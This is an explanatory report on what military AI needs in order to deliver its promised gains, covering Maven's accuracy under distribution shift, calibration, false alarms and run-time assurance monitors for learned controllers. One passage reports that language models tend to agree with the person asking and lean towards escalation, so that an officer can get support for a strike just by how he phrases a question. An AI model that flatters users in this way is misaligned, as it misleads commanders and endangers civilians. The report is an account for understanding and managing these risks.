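# What Military AI Needs to Deliver Its Promised Gains: Robustness, Security and Integration with Warfighters

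## What armed forces expect from AI and what the gains depend on

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise takes human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone video or predicting which aircraft part will fail next. The US Defense Department defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

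Such software is decades old. In the 1990s the US military used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the transport of people and supplies. AI became a strategic priority only in 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group. That year, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to surveillance data, and China published a national AI plan.

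Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* that the number of AI users in the Defense Department rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. In a panel discussion at Special Operations Forces Week, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said he expected AI to make warfighters faster, more precise, better at making decisions and "as lethal as possible". Warfighters are the members of the armed forces who use, command or depend on a system in operations. The user count measures access to AI and does not show whether those 1.5 million people improved in any of these ways.

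Four American bodies appear often in the public record. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI across the Defense Department. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major systems and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into military use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the department, audits all three.

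The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War, after a 2025 executive order by President Trump, although a formal change needs an act of Congress. In November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, because Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term doesn't mark a technical milestone.

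### The main kinds of military AI

**Target recognition** software finds and labels objects in images, video or other sensor data. In Maven, the best-known example, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software directs analysts to a few places in footage that nobody has time to watch in full.

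**Autonomy in vehicles** lets an aircraft, boat or truck carry out part of its mission without a person steering it. According to Defense One (2025), the US Navy's largest effort of this kind is the MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft. Software in uncrewed vehicles maps the surroundings, combines readings from several sensors, detects obstacles and plans a route. Some weapons can also engage targets without direct human involvement. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a two-part study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted at least 50 such systems worldwide. Most of them defend ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles.

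**Decision-support systems** sort information or recommend actions, and a person decides what to do. Project Maven grew into one such system, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and proposes a weapon for each target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Other armed forces have comparable tools. Ukraine used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process imagery and intercepted communications to support targeting. Much decision support takes place far from the fighting. For example, the US Army has worked with IBM to schedule maintenance for its Stryker armoured vehicles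 using sensor readings.

**Language models** produce and analyse text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and a single model can then summarise reports, draft orders and write computer code. The Defense Department gives its whole workforce access to commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, through the site GenAI.mil. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

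An **agent** is a language model connected to tools that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. A language model might draft a request for satellite images, while an agent could also send the request, examine the images and start the next step. CDAO began an "Agent Network" with US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for operations in Asia and the Pacific, and planned to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.

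These kinds of AI often use one another's output. The Maven Smart System uses the output of target recognition software to make its recommendations, so if that software mislabels a truck as a missile launcher, the system can present the truck to a commander as a target with a weapon already proposed.

### Why a model's behaviour comes from data

A programmer can give an ordinary alarm the rule "sound the alarm if the speed exceeds this value", and anyone can read that rule to find out why the alarm sounded. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "this patch of the image is a tank", because tanks turn, throw shadows and stand partly under trees, and each case would need its own rules.

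Engineers build a recognition model from examples instead. People first collect images and mark the tanks in them. The model itself is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers call parameters. The formula turns an image into a label and a score. At the start the parameters are close to random and the labels are useless. A training program runs the model on an image, measures how far the output lies from the human label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times. In symbols, training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

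$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ images, $y_i$ is the label a person gave it, $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $L$ is the size of the error.

The sum covers only the collected images. If none of them shows a tank in snow, snowy tanks have had no influence on the parameters. The model will still give such a tank a label and a score, and either may be wrong. If every tank in the collection stood on sand, parameters that respond to sand also reduce the error, and engineers cannot tell from the average that the model has learned the background along with the vehicle.

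For the same reason, engineers cannot repair a model by correcting a faulty line of code, as they would in ordinary software. They usually gather new examples, retrain the model and then retest the old cases, since changing the parameters can alter answers that used to be right.

Language models are trained in much the same way, except that the text itself supplies most of the labels. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with what the writer wrote.

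Data is therefore a large part of the cost. Maven's algorithms required millions of labelled images, and Defense One reported a $582 million request for a group of items that included data labelling. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI capabilities would succeed unless it put its data in order.

### Seven expected capabilities

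In the strategic half of the CSET study, Konaev and colleagues describe seven capabilities that autonomy and AI could improve, and treat them as complementary.

| Capability | Meaning | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Deciding and acting quickly enough to keep an advantage | Rapid processing of intelligence; air and missile defence that reacts faster than a person |
| Precision | Applying force accurately and discriminately | Automated analysis of surveillance data; identification and tracking of targets |
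| Coordination | Directing forces, machines and allies together | One current picture of the battlefield from reports in many formats |
| Reach | Operating in hostile or remote places, including those without GPS | Uncrewed vehicles that go where commanders would hesitate to send a crew |
| Persistence | Performing continuously over time | Long surveillance, mine clearance, resupply in enemy territory |
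| Lethality | A loosely defined term that takes in combat credibility as well as the ability to kill | Quicker and more accurate decisions by small combat units |
| Endurance | Withstanding attack and harsh conditions until the mission succeeds | Prediction of equipment failures, automated resupply, evacuation of casualties |

A gain in one row can cause a loss in another. In a wargame by the research organisation RAND, players representing the United States and Japan set their air defences to fully autonomous mode to signal resolve towards China. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the defences engaged the missile and fired back at North Korea, which escalated the crisis. Speed can also hurt coordination, because allies reach decisions by negotiation and some lack the technology to keep pace. Gains in endurance can add to soldiers' workload. Research on Army convoys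 that mix crewed and driverless trucks found that the remaining soldiers had more sensing and deciding to do.

Officials mostly cite speed as evidence of success. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures volume, and to judge precision an outsider would also need to know how many of those targets the targeting staff had identified correctly.

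### CSET's warning and the evidence for it

In the near term, Konaev and colleagues worried less about machines replacing people than about systems that fail to deliver what their sponsors promised and inexperienced warfighters who misuse the systems they get. They wrote that many research projects would never produce anything usable and that others would "fail to scale or be fielded yet rarely used". They also saw a risk in over-eager adoption, and gave the example of uncrewed vessels acting as decoys in the South China Sea. A human operator fooled by a decoy may still hold fire to avoid escalation, but an autonomous system designed to engage that type of target will do so.

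They argued that long-term military advantage depends on AI that is robust, resilient, trustworthy and secure. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions differ from those in training and testing. Combat makes this hard because buildings collapse, streets close and civilians move, which changes the scene a model has to interpret. Engineers would need to update the model with new data and validate it, which may be impossible once the system is deployed in a war zone.

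Konaev and colleagues also found that the descriptions of most of the military research programmes they reviewed did not mention safety or security attributes. For the budgetary half of the study, they took the fiscal year 2020 research budget books of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. These books describe 2,312 separate pieces of basic, applied and advanced research. The team searched them for terms such as "unmanned" and "swarm", which identified 789 related to autonomy, and for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which identified 287 related to AI. Some belonged to both groups. The team then read the descriptions of the selected programmes.

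They did not quantify the safety finding, because any keyword search for safety work would have missed relevant programmes or included unrelated ones. The finding rests on their own reading, although specialists who saw the analysis, including some inside the department, largely agreed with it. There were exceptions to the finding, led by DARPA, whose Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme dealt directly with attacks on AI models.

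The finding is only suggestive, because budget descriptions are short public texts and a manager can do careful safety work without mentioning it to Congress. The budget books also cover only research, so they cannot show how thoroughly anyone tested the systems that were later fielded.

Konaev and colleagues expected brittleness and vulnerability to attack to delay the use of AI in operations, but that part of their forecast is out of date. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using Maven, and the department's January 2026 AI strategy put speed of adoption first. The department fielded AI without waiting for proof of robustness, so the conditions CSET listed are more pressing than they were in 2020.

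### Four conditions for a gain

The warning breaks down into four questions about any military AI system:

- Does it work in the field?
- Does it survive attack?
- Do people use it?
- Do they use it well?

Robustness and resilience affect how well AI systems perform in the field, and security affects how well they withstand attack. The gains also depend on use and skill, because systems may be "fielded yet rarely used" or misused by inexperienced warfighters.

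A hypothetical example shows why a system needs a good answer to all four. Suppose an enemy hides 40 missile launchers in a region, and analysts searching drone video by eye find 20. In trials, a target-recognition tool helps the same analysts find 36, so the promised gain is 16 launchers.

If the training images all came from summer, the tool may mark so few launchers in snow that the analysts go back to searching by eye and the gain is lost. Even without snow, the enemy could set out 40 plywood decoys that the tool also marks as launchers. The analysts would then have 76 boxes on their screens, more than half of them around decoys, and commanders might fire missiles at the decoys. A tool that is accurate and hard to fool still adds nothing if the analysts find it slow or awkward and leave it switched off.

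Poor use can leave a force worse off than it would be without the tool. If the tool also marks nine civilian lorries, analysts who approve every box will send all nine forward as targets, an error that the tool has introduced. Checking each box against other intelligence would remove most of them.

The time available to check recommendations matters. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran part of Maven, said the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware reported that one Army corps used it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people had to divide 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to check each one.

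A failure in one of the four conditions can also lead to a failure in another. In experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad, participants lost trust in the machine when it made errors and stayed doubtful even as its performance improved. Even after engineers repair a fault in the field, warfighters may no longer use the tool.

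## Why accuracy falls when field conditions differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes after deployment. It is common in military use because wars start in places and seasons that engineers did not plan for when they collected the training images. Accuracy then falls, and the model's confidence scores may not reflect the drop.

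### From the training set to the field

Suppose engineers train a model to find missile launchers in drone video of a desert. The model receives each frame as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of every pixel. After training, patterns in those numbers, such as a long straight edge or a dark shadow on pale ground, raise the score for "launcher". The shadow pattern depends as much on the desert's pale ground as on the launcher.

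The engineers then test the model on images they held back from training. If those images come from the same flights over the same desert, the shadows and the sand match too, and the model does well. The test estimates the first of these two quantities, while warfighters depend on the second:

$$R_{\text{train}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\qquad R_{\text{field}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{field}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

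$R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{field}}$ are both the average error $L$ over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. They differ only in that $R_{\text{train}}$ uses images from $P_{\text{train}}$, the mix of scenes in the training collection, while $R_{\text{field}}$ uses images from $P_{\text{field}}$, the mix in the war. When the two mixes barely overlap, a low $R_{\text{train}}$ is weak evidence of a low $R_{\text{field}}$.

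Now the unit moves north and it snows. The pale ground turns white, shadows soften, and snow on the launcher breaks up its straight edge. The model does the same arithmetic as before, but the patterns that raised the launcher score are gone, so it misses the launcher. It may also find one of those patterns in a snow-covered bus and mistake the bus for a launcher.

Project Maven lost accuracy in several kinds of field conditions. Much of its early training video came from drones over the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them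 to assess strike damage. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking.

Camouflage has a similar effect. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and had no commercial reason to make it low. (Inputs designed specifically to fool a model are a security problem, and a later section covers them.)

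### Why a wrong answer can carry a high score

Many recognition models end with a step called softmax, which turns the model's internal scores into percentages that add up to 100. If $z_k$ is the internal score for label $k$, the stated confidence in that label is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels, an internal score of 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "lorry" gives a confidence of about 95 percent in "launcher".

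The formula only compares the labels on the list with one another and has no term for an object unlike anything in the training images. It must divide 100 percent between launcher and lorry even for the snow-covered bus, and if the bus's long outline happens to produce scores of 4 and 1, the screen will show a launcher at 95 percent. Training makes this worse. The usual error measure keeps shrinking as confidence in the correct label approaches 100 percent, so the training program keeps pushing the scores apart even after the model labels every training image correctly.

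The US Air Force saw this problem in a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program began with angled views of one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then switched to a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in December 2021 that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

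The numbers are round figures that a general gave in a public talk. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy. The system scored 25 percent in an experiment, but Air Force Times later wrote that this was "in real conditions", which suggests a deployment.

The program lacked confidence calibration, which is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90 percent confidence, about 900 of them are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, according to stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

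$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\Big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60 percent confidence, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. If Simpson's 90 percent figure was the program's average confidence, its ECE was at least 0.65.

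A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a model that gives every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Distribution shift also affects calibration, so engineers who measure calibration on desert images can't assume the model's confidence will be as reliable elsewhere.

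### The Maven accuracy figures

The best-known public figures on the accuracy of a US military AI system date from February 2024 and come from tests of Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that was then Maven's largest operational test bed. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), people in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could drop to 30 percent when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was searching for a new type of object.

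These figures came to sound more certain as they were repeated. Bloomberg's podcast referred to tanks and attributed the low figure to experts, without describing a test or giving the number of images or the rate of false alarms. Air Force Times then described the figures as Pentagon data on "objects" in general, with a rate below 30 percent in adverse conditions.

The comparison with analysts doesn't account for how many images each can review. Mark Munsell, who oversaw the office running Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Bloomberg that Maven's biggest advantage was scale. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over a set of images and the analysts have time to review a tenth of them. If they spot 84 percent of the tanks in those images, they would find about eight, while software that spots 60 percent across the whole set would find 60. Members of the Maven team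 made much the same argument to Manson. They had also struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because nobody had measured how well people did.

War on the Rocks noted in 2026 that no newer figures were public, and that nobody outside the program could say whether the gap between Maven and the analysts had closed, widened or reversed. The 18th Airborne Corps should know, because its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* in 2024 that staff tested the algorithms every 90 days. He said analysts confirmed or rejected each label, and staff compared the results with a baseline from 2020. The results improved every time, he said, but he still gave the Maven Smart System a "C".

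NGA has published claims about its models' accuracy without giving numbers. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from NGA, lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives Maven has helped with, which could mean that the models have matched people or that they are getting closer. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the agency's director on Maven's results for speed, saying that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes during an exercise. NGA has also begun to accredit models against written criteria for accuracy and reliability, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that one Maven model had passed.

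The 60 percent figure comes from software that engineers have since retrained, so it is weak evidence about the system that Harper found more than 100,000 people using in September 2026. But the figure is still the only public comparison with human analysts.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A figure such as "60 percent of tanks" also leaves out how often the software flags something that isn't a tank. Engineers use two rates to cover both kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags, and specificity is the share of everything else that it doesn't flag.

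Take an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. It flags 90 of the launchers. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Of the 585 alerts, only 90 are right, or about 15 percent. The general formula, with $\pi$ as the share of vehicles that are launchers, is

$$\text{share of alerts that are right}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

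Now suppose that field conditions cut sensitivity to 70 percent and specificity to 90 percent.

| | Trial conditions | Field conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 495 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15.4% | 6.6% |
| One analyst's checking time, at a minute per alert | 9.8 hours | 17.7 hours |

The analyst does nearly twice the work and finds fewer launchers. Most of the harm comes from the five-point fall in specificity. A drop in sensitivity alone would have left 12 percent of the alerts correct, compared with 8 percent for a drop in specificity alone.

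Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 vehicles that the tool labels correctly, barely reflects this, falling only from 95 to 90 percent. A tool that never flags anything would be more accurate in both cases, at 99 percent.

False alarms are so common largely because launchers are rare. If half the vehicles were launchers, as might be the case at a known missile base, 95 percent of alerts would be right in trial conditions and 88 percent in the field. So a tool that performs well over an enemy base can give analysts mostly false alarms over a city, even if it still detects the same share of launchers and wrongly flags the same share of other vehicles.

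Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, had this problem. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators there thought the software was useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it with a contractor's help, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A tool with many false alarms can be worth having if someone has time to check the alerts and missing a target would have serious consequences.

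### Language models fail differently

A tester can count a recognition model's mistakes because each output is a label from a fixed list. A language model instead generates open-ended text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece and usually picking among the more likely ones with some randomness. The same question can therefore get a different answer when it is asked again. More generally, according to CSET's summary of *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic AI system will behave exactly as intended.

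A language model asked about an enemy brigade that doesn't exist can still invent a commander, a garrison and a list of equipment, because descriptions of real brigades contain all three. The model's probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, so they are a poor guide to whether the finished sentence is true, and the reader usually doesn't see them.

War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark for this kind of error. "Frontier models" invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of its short factual questions, and did so up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that do not exist. The article doesn't name the models, and the wide range suggests they differed greatly. These rates are not a reliable guide to the error rates of the models warfighters use in 2026. Short factual questions also differ from much staff work, in which an officer supplies the documents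 and asks for a summary.

**Sensitivity to wording.** Each word of a request changes the probabilities of the words in a language model's answer, so "Is the bridge intact?" and "Confirm that the bridge is intact" can produce different answers from the same reports. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that algorithms tend to agree with the person asking, and that several studies had found a tendency towards escalation. An officer who already favours an attack could get support for it just from how he phrases the question.

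Engineers can freeze a recognition model until they decide to retrain it, but commercial developers replace their language models every few months, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Because a model's performance can change with each update, staff then have to retest tasks that the old version handled, such as converting map coordinates in a particular format, just as they would after retraining an image model.

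These errors can add to those of the image models. Manson said that language models speed up the steps after target detection but do not find Maven's targets in imagery themselves. Air Force Times reported that Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If the recognition software mislabels a truck, the language model may then write a well-argued case for striking it.

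One safeguard Manson described is having the model check its own answer before showing it. This catches some errors, but a model that is wrong about a brigade may well fail to detect the mistake. A stronger check is to have the model cite a passage in a supplied document and have a person read that passage.

### Remedies and their limits

Broader training data addresses the cause of the problem. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that brittleness arises when a training set has too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more images by sending out more cars with cameras, but armed forces have few pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles from any angle, so developers increasingly generate artificial ones from real data. Artificial images can supply missing angles and weather, but they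 show those conditions only as their makers imagined them, and a model can learn the quirks of the image generator along with the features of the missile.

People also have to label the collected data. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images, Manson told The Wire China. Commercial firms did better, some more than others. NGA now has a labelling contract worth $700 million.

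**Several sensors** help because they tend to fail in different conditions. Cloud blocks an ordinary camera but not radar, and infrared picks up a warm engine at night. In the earlier example, a sensor had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. If the tool uses two such sensors with independent errors and raises an alert only when both agree, it flags 81 launchers and about 25 other vehicles. That makes 77 percent of alerts right instead of 15 percent, but the tool misses nine more launchers. In practice the errors are partly linked, which would make the gain smaller. For example, a tarpaulin over a hot lorry of the right length might mislead both sensors.

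**Detection of unfamiliar inputs** can warn analysts that an image is unlike the training data, which softmax does not do. One method compares the model's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images and raises a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold. This works best on obviously unusual images, such as those taken through a lens covered in spray. The snow-covered bus is harder to detect because the model may give it the same "long vehicle" numbers as a launcher. After the first snowfall, every image may trigger a warning, correctly indicating the shift but leaving analysts without a usable tool.

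**Abstention** means that when the model's confidence is below a set level, it gives no answer and passes the image to a person. If the model is well calibrated, a commander can set that level according to how serious an error would be. The Air Force program's model was so poorly calibrated that a cut-off at 80 percent could have let most of its wrong answers through. Abstention also returns work to analysts, especially in the worst conditions.

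**Retraining on data from operations** has the best public evidence behind it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps gathered more satellite imagery and asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms. The companies retrained the algorithms on pictures of the Russian tank column on the road to Kyiv, sometimes overnight, according to Bateman and Manson. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10 and 30 percent began to recover. By May the corps was regularly passing the locations of Russian equipment to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day, Kraus reports. The Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of that work.

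One round of retraining may take a single night, but recovering accuracy took weeks or months because people first had to collect and label the images. The Russian column was also unusually easy to photograph because it was large and visible from space. An enemy that hid its forces or destroyed satellites would leave fewer images to train on. Contracts can also limit training data. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because it never secured the rights from its vendors.

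Some companies say they can now shorten the retraining cycle. Striveworks (2026), which sells software for maintaining models, announced that it had retrained models within hours during a US Navy demonstration and moved them between vessels and sensors at sea. The company claimed that accuracy held up as conditions changed, but its announcement included no accuracy figures or independent evaluation.

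The alternative is to collect the data before the war. In 2023 Maven began gathering imagery of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and its staff eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even with all that imagery, Manson told The Wire China, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

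## Keeping AI systems within safe limits

Retraining and extra sensors make a model's errors rarer but can't eliminate them, so engineers also limit the harm an error can do. They specify the conditions in which the system may operate and add simpler software that can overrule the model.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. The term comes from driverless cars, whose makers might specify motorways in daylight and dry weather. Engineers write the domain as a list of measurable limits, because software can't check a phrase like "moderate seas". For each limit they also decide how the system will detect a breach and what it will do next. Part of the list for an uncrewed patrol boat might look like this (the numbers are invented):

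| Condition | Limit | How the boat checks | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | Up to 1.5 metres | Motion sensors in the hull | Slow down and return to harbour |
| Position | Inside the patrol area | Satellite navigation, compared with speed and heading | Turn back |
| Traffic | At most five vessels within a kilometre | Radar | Hand over to a remote operator |
| Radio link | A message at least every 30 seconds | Timer | Stop, then return after ten minutes |

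*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyzes the safety of a hypothetical flight test named "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly an aircraft back into formation with a lead aircraft. The network could take control only after a human pilot had entered the test range, and the pilot would take over again before leaving. The system also had to stay safe for "reasonable" speeds, turn rates and altitudes of the lead aircraft. Engineers would have to define "reasonable" in numbers before they could program the check.

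Position and wave height are fairly easy to measure. Distribution shift, such as a recent change in enemy camouflage, is harder to detect because no sensor on the boat can measure it directly and detectors for unfamiliar images are unreliable.

Each response can also fail. Stopping works for a boat but not for a jet in flight. Returning to base requires working navigation, and handing control to a person requires a radio link and enough time for that person to understand the situation. If the operator of a jet flying at 400 knots takes ten seconds to work out what is wrong, the jet travels about two kilometres in that time.

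### One cycle of run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses a simpler, verified monitor that takes over when a complex controller is about to leave safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the complex part the primary controller. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the monitor checks only the commands and the vehicle's state.

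Many times a second, the primary controller proposes an action, such as a turn. The monitor predicts the state of the vehicle a moment later if it carries out that action. If the predicted state is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the monitor replaces it with a command from a backup controller that engineers have verified. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching condition as

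$$u_{\text{act}}(x)=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x)\in C_S\\[2pt] u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup command and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the vehicle. $\phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x)$ is the predicted state one time step later, and $C_S$ is the set of safe states.

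A state belongs to $C_S$ only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on. Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the truck moves 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres from the boundary, the learned controller commands the truck to keep going. This would leave it 41 metres away at the next check, with enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At that next check, continuing would leave the truck 39 metres away, still short of the boundary but too close to stop in time. The backup therefore brakes immediately, and the truck stops 1 metre before the boundary.

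Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat that work when the primary controller changes. Airliners used a similar arrangement before anyone put neural networks in control. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

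The guarantee depends on how accurately the equations predict the vehicle's motion. On a wet road, the truck's brakes might slow it by only 4 metres a second every second. It would then need 50 metres to stop and would end up 9 metres past the boundary, even though the monitor had worked as designed. Engineers can assume a wet road at all times, but then the truck stops about 10 metres too early on dry days. In a tight space, a monitor with very cautious assumptions can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from finishing its job.

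### Collision avoidance in the F-16

The best-documented military use of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots and entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, and when it detects an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Weber (2024) reported in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

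Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, or about 3,000 feet every three seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

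Air Combat Command lists preventing ground collisions and activating only when necessary among the design requirements for Auto GCAS. These conflict, because a system that pulls up early interrupts pilots flying low on purpose, while one that waits longer has less room for error. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That count doesn't measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

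Preventing ground collisions is unusually well suited to a monitor because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and everyone agrees that a collision should be avoided.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to find out whether a learned controller could fly a dogfight safely. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and added offensive ones later. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, and that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

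Engineers often revised the software overnight and flew it the next morning. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited this pace to the aircraft's "safety trip system", which disconnects the software under test when the aircraft reaches a set limit. The team could therefore change the AI pilot without creating a new airworthiness problem. Fast revision mattered because the first live flights had shown some differences from the simulated results, though no major problems (DARPA, 2023).

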